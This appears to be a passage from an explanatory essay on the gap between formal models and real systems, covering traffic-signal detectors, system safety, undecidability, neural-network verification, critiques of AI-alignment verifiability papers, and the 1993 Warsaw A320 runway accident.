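# Limits of formal models and computation in predicting how systems behave in practice

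## What is the gap between a model of a system and the system in use?

Engineers try to predict what a system will do before anyone depends on it, mainly with specifications, proofs, simulations and statistics. All of these work on a model, which is a description of the system or its surroundings that keeps some features and leaves out the rest. The system itself runs in a world that the model covers only in part.

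Traffic lights are a small example of this gap. Many turn green for a side road only when a detector in the asphalt registers a waiting vehicle, so their designers have to decide what a vehicle is like. In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) notes that the designers' model of traffic includes how much metal a car contains and how long it takes to cross the junction. A bicycle contains far less metal, and cyclists often have trouble getting the light to change. Smith also once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the cross traffic got a green light, because the tractor was slower than the model allowed for. Both problems can occur even when the detector, wiring and controller all work as designed.

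Smith attributed the cyclist's trouble to a shortage of iron, which is not quite right. The usual detector is an inductive loop, a coil of wire in the road that carries an alternating current. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Detector Handbook* (2006), a vehicle above the loop lowers the loop's inductance through eddy currents, small circulating currents in conductive metal. The iron in an engine raises the inductance, but by less than the eddy currents lower it. The loop can therefore detect an aluminium bicycle too. But a bicycle disturbs the loop much less than a car does, and a later Federal Highway Administration guide explains that the electronics register a vehicle only if the disturbance reaches a preset threshold.

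Official advice and cyclists' reports differ on whether the loops miss bicycles. In Australia, the NSW Government's *Bicycle detection factsheet* (2021) says the loops should detect even a carbon-fibre bicycle, from the metal in its pedals or wheels, if the rider stops on the loop and stays there. But The Conversation's *Seeing red* describes a survey that asked 2,061 Australian cyclists whether they stopped at red lights. About 37% had ridden through one at some time, and 24.2% of those (about 9% of all respondents) gave as a reason that the loop had not detected them. In Norway, Science Norway's *Why don't cyclists just stop at red lights?* reported the same complaint about lights that "never turn green".

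The survey recorded what riders believed and did not test any loops. Both sides may well be right, because a loop can be sensitive enough to detect a bicycle in the best spot even if riders do not know where that spot is.

### What a proof, a simulation and a field test would each catch

Suppose an engineer requires that such a light never give both roads green at the same time, and that it give the side road a green within 90 seconds if the loop reports a vehicle and keeps reporting it. Written in a precise logical language, these two requirements would be a formal specification, a statement of what the system must or must not do. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, or an exhaustive check by machine, that a program or design satisfies its formal specification. A simple traffic-light controller has few enough states for a machine to check them all. Suppose the check succeeds.

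The second requirement has the form "if P, then Q", and in logic a statement of that form is true whenever P is false. The loop never reports the bicycle, so P stays false all morning, and the light meets its specification even though it stays red and the cyclist is still waiting.

The failure came from a false domain assumption, which is a statement about the world that must be true for a system that meets its specification to achieve its purpose. Here the assumption is that everyone who wants to cross brings enough metal, and stops close enough to the wire, to pass the threshold. The proof assumes this. That is the core of Smith's complaint that a proof of correctness compares a program with a specification and does not check either against the world.

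A simulation runs the model on a computer to see what follows from it, and it has a similar weakness. If the simulated traffic is all cars, no simulated bicycle ever waits. If the engineer adds bicycles, she has to enter a figure for how strongly a bicycle disturbs the loop, and that figure is again part of her model. Smith concludes that simulation tests the fit between program and model and never the fit between model and world. (Adding the bicycles might still prompt her to go out and measure one, which is worth something.)

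The missing step is validation, which means checking that the specification, and the system that follows it, are what people need in the real setting. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as showing that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as showing that the product does its intended job in its intended environment. NASA's "verification" is broader than formal verification because it includes tests and inspections. NASA also accepts validation under simulated conditions, but if Smith is right, that kind of validation misses whatever the simulation leaves out. A better way to validate the traffic light would be to have someone ride up to it on a bicycle at six in the morning.

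The junction in the cyclists' case consists of more than equipment. It also includes riders with habits, a road authority that chooses the threshold and decides whether to mark the loop, and a law against crossing on red. This makes it a sociotechnical system, meaning a technical artefact together with the people, organisations and rules through which it has its effects. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) similarly defines AI systems as technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. The definition matters for deciding how to fix a failure as well as who is to blame. The cheapest remedy for the cyclists is to paint a mark on the sensitive spot, which shows riders where it is without changing the electronics.

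### Reliability and safety

Everything in the cyclist's junction was reliable in the engineering sense. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is a different property, as the example of two electric heaters shows.

A system can be reliable without being safe. An old bar heater that has worked every time for thirty years will still set fire to a blanket that falls on it. A newer heater has a tilt switch so sensitive that it cuts the power whenever somebody walks across the floor. This heater is unreliable and often leaves its owner cold, but it is unlikely to burn the house down.

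The blanket against the glowing bar is a hazard and the fire is an accident. An accident is an event that causes a loss people want to avoid, such as death, injury or the wrongful refusal of a benefit. A hazard is a system state that leads to an accident when it meets unfavourable conditions in the environment. Dobbe takes this definition from Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In Smith's tractor story, the hazard was a green light for the cross traffic while a vehicle was still in the junction. An accident would also have needed a driver who set off without looking. The definition is useful because designers can control the light but not the driver's attention. They can rule the hazard out with a safety constraint, a limit on the system's behaviour that keeps it out of hazardous states. Here the constraint is that the cross road gets no green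 light until the junction is empty. Enforcing it takes a sensor that registers tractors, so safety still depends on how well the system's model matches the real traffic.

Engineers who try to make every part more reliable can miss the danger. Leveson points out in *An Introduction to System Safety* that accidents have happened while all the components worked as specified, and that many failures put nobody in danger. Reliability and safety can even conflict. Shutting a system down is often the right way to prevent a hazard, but it makes the system less reliable. Raising the pressure at which a tank bursts makes the tank more reliable, but a burst may then do more damage.

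Safety is an emergent property, which means it belongs to the whole system and cannot be determined by examining the parts one at a time. Leveson's example is a valve in a spacecraft. An engineer can work out how reliable the valve is, but it is meaningless to call it safe or unsafe without knowing what it connects to and what happens when it closes. Similarly, the touchy switch suits a heater but would be dangerous on an aircraft engine because, as Leveson (2003) observes in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, an aircraft cannot always shut its systems down.

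### Four reasons why a prediction can fail

The cyclist's red light shows one way a prediction can go wrong. There are others, and people arguing about the limits of prediction often fail to distinguish between them.

Some yes-or-no questions about what programs will do are undecidable, which means that no single algorithm answers them correctly in every case. This would be true even with a perfect description of the program and an arbitrarily fast computer. Engineers work around the problem by narrowing the question, restricting the programs they write, or accepting a checking tool that sometimes returns "don't know". The problem doesn't arise for the traffic-light controller, because a computer can go through all its states.

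The bicycle and tractor cases are different because the model omits something. More computing power doesn't help here, and somebody has to go and look at the system in use. California Vehicle Code's *Section 21450.5* (2023) corrects one such omission by requiring new vehicle-actuated signals, and old ones that get a new loop, to detect bicycles and motorcycles as far as is feasible. Other omissions will always remain, because a model has to ignore most of the world to be useful.

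Some events are too rare to measure. An engineer may know that a fault could give both roads at a junction a green light, and her model can include it. But if the fault occurs once in ten million hours, which is more than 1,100 years, watching the junction for a decade would tell her almost nothing about the rate. By contrast, a detector that misses bicycles would be noticed within a week. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a textbook chapter on safety-related software, states more generally that software engineering has no practical statistical method, including testing, for assessing risk at the level that acceptable safety demands. When engineers can't measure how often an event occurs, they have to rely on other kinds of evidence or design the system so that the event does less harm.

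People also change what they do, which can make a model inaccurate even if it was accurate when the light was installed. The Australian riders said that on early trips they waited and rolled over different parts of the road but got no green, so on later trips they rode through. The designers could have correctly observed beforehand that cyclists at this junction stop at red, but some cyclists stopped doing so after the light failed to change for them. Dobbe describes something similar among trained operators, who depart from designers' procedures for sensible reasons, either to save time or because they have learned a better way from experience.

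He also describes a case in which the predictions contribute to the change. Police forces use software to predict where crime will occur. Officers make more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already police heavily, and those arrests become training data for the next version of the software. A more careful survey before installation does not solve this problem, because the behaviour in question does not exist yet. It helps to keep monitoring the system after it is in use, and to have somebody with the authority to alter it.

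These limits are different, so a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, a faster computer would not help in the cyclist example, and fieldwork cannot make an undecidable question decidable.

### Two claims

Much of the argument about prediction and safety comes down to two claims, and the second is supposed to follow from the first.

The first claim, that no formal or computational model captures all the behaviour of a sociotechnical system, is close to trivial if read literally. Smith holds that models work by leaving things out, and a model of the junction that left out nothing would be a second junction. Every model fails to match the world in countless ways, most of them harmless. The loop, for example, does not register the colour of the cars. The stronger version worth testing is that some omissions will matter for safety, and that designers cannot reliably tell beforehand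 which ones.

The second claim is that safety work should therefore prevent the accidents people can foresee and limit the effects of those they cannot. This wording comes from Leveson's description of system safety, the engineering discipline that identifies hazards and eliminates or controls them throughout a system's life. In issue 31 of NASA's *ASK Magazine*, she writes that it sets out "to prevent foreseeable accidents and minimize the effects of unforeseen ones", and her 2003 white paper has nearly the same sentence. In both places she describes what the discipline does and does not derive it from a theorem about models, so the "therefore" needs a separate argument.

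The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex, and their parts so tightly linked, that they will have accidents nobody can foresee or prevent. He concluded that people should not build such systems where an accident would be extremely serious. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) accepts much of the premise but rejects the conclusion. It argues that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but can prevent whole classes of accident by analysing hazards. They can also often reduce the consequences without a complete list of causes. A ship, for example, carries lifeboats although nobody has worked out every way it might sink.

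Traffic law has a modest fallback that, like a lifeboat, does not depend on what caused the failure. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 723* (2026) lets a cyclist or motorcyclist go through a vehicle-actuated red light after two full signal cycles or two minutes, whichever comes first, if the way is clear. California's rule addresses a cause that its legislators foresaw, but Louisiana's works whether the problem is a carbon frame, a badly chosen stopping place or a broken detector loop, without anyone having to list those causes first. The drawback is that the rider must judge alone whether it is safe to cross against the light.

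## What about a system's behaviour can no computation settle?

A computer can check a simple traffic-light controller by going through all its states. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no method can check every program, even with unlimited time. The proof fits in a paragraph, and its details matter because writers on AI have drawn conclusions that it does not support.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

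Some programs stop and others run forever. The halting problem is to find a method that takes any program and any input and always determines correctly whether the program will stop. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a week might stop later.

Suppose somebody has written a checker called Halts that reads the text of any program and an input, and always answers correctly whether the program would stop on that input. We could then write another program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program P and calls Halts to find out whether P would stop when given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no.

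When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if Halts returns "stops" and stops if Halts returns "loops", so Halts is wrong either way. The same argument applies to any checker anyone could write, so the halting problem is undecidable.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the undecidability of halting to every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever returns zero or whether it always returns an even number. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

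### From halting to safety

Safety usually concerns what a program does along the way as well as its final output, so it helps to prove the safety case directly. Let the forbidden act be turning both roads green. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new controller that works as follows:

1. Keep both roads on red and simulate M running on w, without passing any of M's commands to the real lights.
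2. If the simulation finishes, turn both roads green.

The controller reaches step 2 only if M halts on w, so "this controller never turns both roads green" is true exactly when M runs forever. The controller can be written mechanically, without knowing how M behaves. A checker that always decided correctly whether a program performs the forbidden act could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist. The same argument works if the forbidden act is deleting a file or sending an email.

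Every safety checker for arbitrary programs must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer, give no answer, or return "don't know". Anyone who runs a program on a given input for long enough will see any forbidden action it takes, but no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program.

Undecidability rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't imply that a given program is beyond proof. For example, a reader can easily see that a controller with no instruction for turning on the second green light is safe.

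### Programs that somebody designed to be checked

An engineer needs to verify only the program she is about to install, not arbitrary software. She can choose how to write it, and if she can't prove one version safe, she can replace it with a simpler one.

For example, an engineer can give a traffic-light controller a single variable that holds the name of the road with the green light, or "none", and let only that variable set the lights. Both roads can then never be green together, whatever the rest of the code does, even if it contains Turing's machine M. If M never stops, the lights may get stuck, so she adds a timer that changes the variable after 90 seconds regardless. She can prove that the roads are never green together and that the lights don't get stuck without knowing whether M halts.

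This reply is correct, and it answers most fears about the halting problem. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make the same reply about AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They argue that the impossibility concerns an arbitrary system, and that developers can build systems from parts and operations they have already proved sound. Symons and Horner (2019) defend the claim in their title, *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, but acknowledge that probably no practising scientist in the field is seeking a general solution. They also observe that engineers in practice set aside the self-referential cases on which Turing's proof depends.

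A strict checker rejects some safe programs because it cannot verify that they are safe, but this trade-off is usually worthwhile.

The reply is weaker where the person responsible for safety doesn't choose the program. App stores distribute code by strangers, and AI agents write code and then run it. One answer is to require suppliers to provide a proof with each program. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical and always ends, so a small trusted checker can reject any program without a valid proof. This works for properties that someone can state in terms of the program itself, such as "never writes outside this folder". Proving that the program won't harm something elsewhere in the world also requires a good description of that world, which is a separate difficulty from undecidability.

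### Finite systems can still be too large

Turing's proof assumes a machine with unlimited memory. Every real computer has finite memory and so a finite number of states. If it gets no new input and runs for more steps than it has states, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Halting is therefore decidable in principle for real machines.

The principle is not much use by itself. A system of 100 components with 10 states each has 10^100 joint states, and a computer that examined a billion of them per second would need about 3 × 10^83 years to examine them all. Engineers call this exponential growth in the number of states state-space explosion.

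The number of paths through a program grows in a similar way. Symons and Horner consider a 1,000-line program with a two-way branch every ten lines, which has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible paths, too many to test them all. But two paths often reach the same state, and a checker that records the states it has visited can treat them as one from then on.

A model checker is a program that explores the reachable states of a finite model and reports any route to a forbidden one. Several techniques keep it from having to visit the states one at a time:

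- **Symmetry.** If the 100 components are identical and interchangeable, it only matters how many of them are in each state. That leaves about 4 × 10^12 combinations instead of 10^100.
- **Independent steps.** Ten steps that don't affect each other can happen in 3,628,800 orders, all with the same result. If the property doesn't depend on the order, the checker follows just one.
- **Sets of states.** The formula "component 1 is off" describes 10^99 joint states in one short line, and the checker can calculate with formulas like this directly.
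- **Abstraction.** To prove that both roads never go green, the checker can forget how many cars are waiting and allow for any number. If the simplified system never reaches the forbidden state, neither does the detailed one. If the simplified system does reach it, the alarm may be false, and the checker puts some detail back and tries again.

None of these is guaranteed to help. Symmetry doesn't help with 100 components that are all different, and a crude abstraction may produce only false alarms. How much a checker can verify depends on the system's structure, which is another reason to design systems with checking in mind.

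### How hard it is to verify a neural network

Neural networks are a good test of these ideas because nobody writes them line by line. Many consist of units called ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A fixed network of such units always finishes its calculation, so whether it halts is not in question. A typical verification question is whether any input within given ranges leads to a forbidden output.

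*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that this question is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check, and if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Every known method for NP-complete problems becomes impractically slow in the worst case. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, but nobody has proved it.

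The proof encodes logic puzzles as networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, the solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Give the network one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. A single ReLU can then score the clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

This score is 1 if at least one part of the clause holds and 0 if none does. Adding up the scores shows whether all the clauses are satisfied. Inputs such as 0.5 could produce a full score even when the puzzle has no solution, so each variable gets two more units that compute ReLU(a) − 2 × ReLU(a − 0.5), which between 0 and 1 is zero only at the two ends. The network can reach a full score with every input at 0 or 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve all 3-SAT puzzles fast.

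The difficulty arises because each ReLU can be active or inactive. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a naive solver may end up trying every combination, and the number of combinations is exponential in the number of units. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of its networks has 300 units, which gives about 2 × 10^90 combinations. The solver delayed splitting into cases as long as possible and handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods did.

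Later tools also calculate bounds on each unit's value. If a unit computes p − q, with p between 2 and 3 and q between 0 and 1, its value lies between 1 and 3. The unit is therefore always active, so the solver can skip the inactive case. It splits only the units whose range includes zero, then recalculates the bounds for each half.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools on the 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%). It proved that the property held in 1,982 and found counterexamples in the other 1,182. The runner-up solved 3,108, and its makers had Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code write it over two months. Running times on the ACAS Xu problems originally ranged from seconds to days, and some problems never finished. In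 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs | Property | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | the right turn advice in given situations | 186 of 186 |
| Control tasks (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | a system that starts in a safe region stays there | 12 of 12 |
| Image generation (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | the generated image shows a vehicle at the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
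| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | small changes to the pixels do not change the label | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are by far the largest networks in the table, but they have only five inputs, each of which varies over a small range. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions or more. The transformers in the competition use the same basic design as large language models, but they had only two or three layers because their proposers had shrunk them to make verification feasible.

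The properties proved are also narrow. A proof of robustness usually covers only one photograph and the images that differ from it by a tiny amount in each pixel. The verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample, although the winner did so only once.

Networks, like other software, can be designed for checking. An engineer who simplifies a traffic-light controller for this purpose loses almost nothing, but one who simplifies an image classifier gives up a lot of accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers that their developer trained to be provably robust. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, one such network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, while ordinary classifiers get well over 90% right. A verifier could prove the network both correct and robust on 66.0%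 of the images. For a network trained to withstand pixel changes four times as large, accuracy was 57.2%, and the verifier could prove it correct and robust on 35.5%. Even with this training, every tool failed on at least 22 of the 60 hard problems the competition selected from such networks.

### Forecasting a path and proving a bound

A system can also be unpredictable when its rule is known exactly and is easy to compute. One such rule replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Applied repeatedly from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994.

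Now suppose that the true starting value was 0.3000000001. A substitution shows what happens to the error. Write x as sin²θ, for some angle θ. Then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

So each step doubles the angle, along with any error in it. The angles for the two starting values differ by about 1.1 × 10^-10 radians. The difference grows to about 10^-7 after 10 steps, about 10^-4 after 20, and 0.12 after 30. After 33 steps it is 0.94, more than half a right angle, and the forecast is useless.

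In a system with sensitivity to initial conditions, small errors in the starting value grow over time. Faster computers don't help, because the missing information is in the starting value. If the error doubles at each step, each extra correct decimal digit in the measurement extends the forecast by only three to four steps. A forecast 1,000 steps ahead would then require about 300 correct digits at the start, more than any instrument can provide for any physical quantity.

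We can still easily prove that x never leaves the range from 0 to 1. For any x in that range, x(1 − x) is at least 0 and at most 1/4, so the next value is also between 0 and 1. The same reasoning applies to every later step. Engineers call a condition like this an invariant. If the only safety requirement is that x stay in that range, the system is provably safe even though nobody can forecast where x will be.

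An invariant can be proved only if it is true. Almost every starting value eventually takes x above 0.99, so preventing this would require a different system. Averages can also remain predictable. Over a long run, x is above 0.9 about 20% of the time for almost every starting value, although nobody can forecast far ahead which steps will be above 0.9.

The control tasks in the competition require the same kind of proof, that a system in a safe region stays there. Another problem set, on the stability of a small drone, uses a neural network to model the drone's physics, so the proof applies to the drone only as far as the network models it accurately.

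### What the papers on AI prove

Several papers apply these theorems to AI alignment, meaning whether an AI system does what people intend. Their mathematics is mostly standard, but the step from the theorems to conclusions about alignment is disputable.

Melo and colleagues assume a "judge", a function that approves or rejects each output. They use Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide for every AI program whether the judge would approve all its outputs. They recommend building systems that are certain to halt, and claim that this makes their other properties decidable. That is true only if the inputs are limited in length. For example, using M and w again, we can write a program that reads a number n, simulates M on w for n steps, and outputs "forbidden" if M has stopped by then and "fine" otherwise. This program halts for every n, but whether it ever outputs "forbidden"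 depends on whether M halts on w.

If every input has at most a fixed length, a computer can in principle try them all. Melo and colleagues accept that this is impractical, since text of only 100 characters could mean more than 10^240 inputs. They more usefully propose a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with a harmless default. The system then satisfies the judge by construction, just as the single variable keeps both roads from going green. They recognise that all the difficulty then lies in writing the judge.

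Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports a proof that a simplified form of "semantic self-verification" is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a set of ambiguous terms has any consistent reading under given constraints, and the proof again uses a reduction from 3-SAT. Young concludes that verifying an AI's compliance with a specification is infeasible in edge cases. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the 3,164 problems solved in the competition also belong to an NP-complete class. It remains open how often realistic instructions produce the hard cases.

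Young also argues that no specification (I) can capture all the information in an external concept (O) such as "harm". That is, I(O; I) < H(O) whenever H(O) > 0, where H(O) is the uncertainty about O and I(O; I) is how much of it the specification removes. This requires the further premise that a specification always leaves something about O open. Without that premise, O could be a coin toss and the specification an accurate record of how it landed, which would remove all the uncertainty. Most people would probably accept the premise for harm, but it nearly restates the conclusion.

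Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the strongest claims. He argues that verifiably safe general AI is a structural conflict, "not an engineering target deferred by current limitations". To argue that restricting the question to finite systems doesn't remove the problem, he uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. It follows that no general method can certify safety across finite configurations of every size. He grants that certifying any one fixed finite system is decidable, although possibly intractable. A machine about to be switched on is one such system. People can also prove things about all sizes of a particular design. For example, if traffic lights pass round a single token and only the light holding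 it can be green, then no two lights are ever green together, however many lights there are.

His results on self-modification concern a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. He proves that for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change preserves its safety status. He then infers that even when the current version is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. The inference fails for his own example, in which "safe" means that a program gives an answer for every input, and the rule removes every answer except the one for input 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always returns "no" is always right.

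He also concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing. A counterexample is a program whose every new version returns the previous version's answer plus one. It never stops changing, but if the first version answers every input, so do all the later ones. His theorem covers only rules that turn some safe programs into unsafe ones, and a careful designer would choose a rule that provably doesn't. He also argues that using one AI to supervise another leads to an endless regress, but his proof assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself under a rule that makes some safe programs unsafe, and a supervisor could instead be a fixed program.

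His last main theorem is correct and easy to follow. For any verifier that checks a system's outputs on finitely many inputs and passes the system if they are all good, some system behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. This seriously limits testing, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the program and reasons about it. For example, a one-line proof can cover every value that 4x(1 − x) will ever take.

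## What does a proof of correctness prove?

On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, because international tension was fairly low, the warning system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected its own signals reflected off the rising moon.

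Smith opens his 1985 argument with this case, which he takes from newspaper reports of that December. He adds that a first attempt to override the false signal failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable. Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but Smith sees no reason to think a proof would have prevented the alarm. He assumes that the proof exists and contains no mistakes, so his doubt doesn't depend on undecidability.

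### A proof compares two descriptions

Designers begin with a model of the problem. For a warning system, for example, they might assume that any strong echo comes from a missile, an aircraft or a satellite.

They then write two texts in the model's terms, the specification and the program. In Smith's example of a milk round, the specification is that the driver makes one delivery at each store by the shortest route. The program lists the steps for doing this, such as going four blocks north, turning right and stopping at the grocer's. A proof of correctness relates the program to the specification.

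If the model has no category for the moon, neither the specification nor the program mentions it. The proof can then succeed even though the finished system mistakes the moon for missiles. Smith says that calling this result correctness is "somewhere between misleading and immoral". His term is relative consistency, meaning that the program agrees with the specification, whether or not either fits the world.

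A specification can also fail to capture what its writer wants, even in pure arithmetic. Smith imagines a program that should split a number C into two factors. To meet its specification, the program must return numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that it does, enters 14, and gets back 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. She adds that neither number may be 1, but a new version that returns −1 and −14 satisfies that specification too. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 rules out those answers, but then no program can satisfy the specification for 13, which is prime.

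Smith does think attempting a proof is useful, because it makes people spell out their model, and they often notice mistakes like this one in the process. But when a proof attempt fails, the fault may be in the specification as easily as in the program, and in practice people usually adjust both until the two match.

Everyday objects are harder to specify than arithmetic. Suppose a company orders refrigerators and wants a contract so precise that it could accept any product that meets the terms. The contract requires an inside temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, half a cubic metre of space, at most 200 watts of power and a cost below $100. A cold plastic bag might qualify, and so might a refrigerator that weighs a ton or shoots out projectiles when opened. The contract is also too strict, because a good refrigerator gets warmer than 6 degrees if its owner unplugs it or puts a running toaster inside.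 People who sign contracts fill such gaps with common sense, which programs lack.

When a system has human operators, its designer may specify only the machine's internal actions, because it is hard to state formally what the operators will do. The proof may then show, for example, that the system will raise the voltage on a certain line, but not that it will launch a missile only if an attack is real, which is what people want to know.

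### Writing the assumptions down

One answer to Smith is to put the missing facts about the world into the proof as premises. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, show how to do this. They separate three kinds of statement:

- The requirement, R, is what people want to be true in the world.
- The specification, S, is what the machine does where it meets the world.
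- The domain assumptions, K, are what is true of the world whatever the machine does. (Jackson and Zave write E, for environment.)

The engineer's task is to find an S for which she can prove

K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on the right follows logically from those on the left. A proof of correctness in Smith's sense compares the program only with S. Jackson and Zave's formula shows what else must be true for the program to be useful.

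Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. One requirement is that nobody gets in without paying, so the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins. The controlling computer cannot detect entries. It can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. The derivation therefore needs facts about turnstiles:

1. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push. The number of entries is therefore never greater than the number of pushes, and it is enough for the computer to ensure that pushes never exceed coins.
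2. Nobody can push a locked barrier. The computer can therefore prevent a further push by locking the barrier whenever pushes equal coins.
3. A hydraulic damper puts at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and the next push comes at least 10 milliseconds after that. The computer therefore has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier.

Together these give entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins. If a child climbs over the barrier and gets in free, the proof is still valid, but one of its assumptions is false. Because the assumptions are written down, someone can test them at the zoo. Jackson and Zave point out, for instance, that two pushes without an entry between them would refute the first assumption.

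The other requirement is that everyone who pays gets in. No machine could literally guarantee this, since a police cordon or a slow visitor at the front of the queue might keep people out. Jackson and Zave instead require only that the machine not prevent anyone who has paid from entering. This is close to the retreat that Smith warns about, but here the weaker requirement is written down and the zoo's owner can object to it.

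The formula also helps explain why false assumptions can go unnoticed. According to *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), a specification gives the programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about its environment. But a programmer who doesn't need to know about turnstiles is unlikely to notice a false assumption about them.

### The landing at Warsaw

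On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw. One of the two pilots and one passenger died.

An airliner slows down after landing with wheel brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift and so put the aircraft's weight onto its wheels. Thrust reversers direct engine thrust forwards. Using either in flight could cause a crash, so the A320's computers allowed them only on the ground. The computers had to infer from sensors in the landing gear whether the aircraft had landed. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

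- The ground spoilers extended if the shock absorbers of both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The thrust reversers deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

In Jackson and Zave's terms, these conditions are S. The requirement R is that the spoilers and reversers work whenever the aircraft has landed and never while it is flying. For S to guarantee R, the designers needed two domain assumptions. The first is that an aircraft in flight never meets the conditions, and nothing at Warsaw contradicted it. The second is that an aircraft meets them almost immediately after landing, but at Warsaw this took nine seconds.

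| Seconds after first contact | Metres from start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | The right main wheels touch the runway |
| 3 | 1,028 | The nose wheels touch |
| 4 | 1,113 | The pilot has selected full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 | The left shock absorber registers the landing, and the computers release the spoilers and reversers |
| 11 | 1,680 | The spoilers are fully extended |
| 14 | 1,900 | The reversers reach full power |
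| 31 | 2,800 | The aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
| 34 | 2,890 | It hits an embankment |

The delay came partly from the crew's precautions against the wind. Other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, so the crew flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked to the right against a crosswind and touched down on the right-hand wheels first. At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight, and too little rested on the left landing gear to compress its shock absorber. The pilots apparently believed both landing gears were firmly down.

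The aircraft travelled 755 metres during those nine seconds. The commission calculated that it would have needed about 310 metres beyond the end of the runway to stop. The delay therefore plausibly decided the outcome, but the commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, because the tailwind was well over the 10-knot limit and they could still have abandoned the landing. It listed the design of the braking systems, which the crew could not override, and gaps in the operating manual as factors that affected what the crew did.

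The report's description of the aircraft says that the wheel brakes did not depend on the shock absorbers, but its analysis says that all three systems did. The argument here needs only the spoilers and reversers. The commission found the aircraft serviceable, and both systems started once their conditions were met, so the logic seems to have done what its designers specified. A proof that the software implemented S would have been sound but would not have helped on that runway.

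It isn't even clear when the aircraft had "landed". The commission's synopsis describes a very light touch that did not compress the left leg enough, but elsewhere the report says that the left gear touched the runway only after nine seconds. Jackson and Zave recommend that engineers first write down, in ordinary language, how to recognise what each formal term refers to. Doing this for "has landed" would have raised the question of whether an aircraft with its nose wheels and one main leg on the ground has landed.

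### The dispute over program verification

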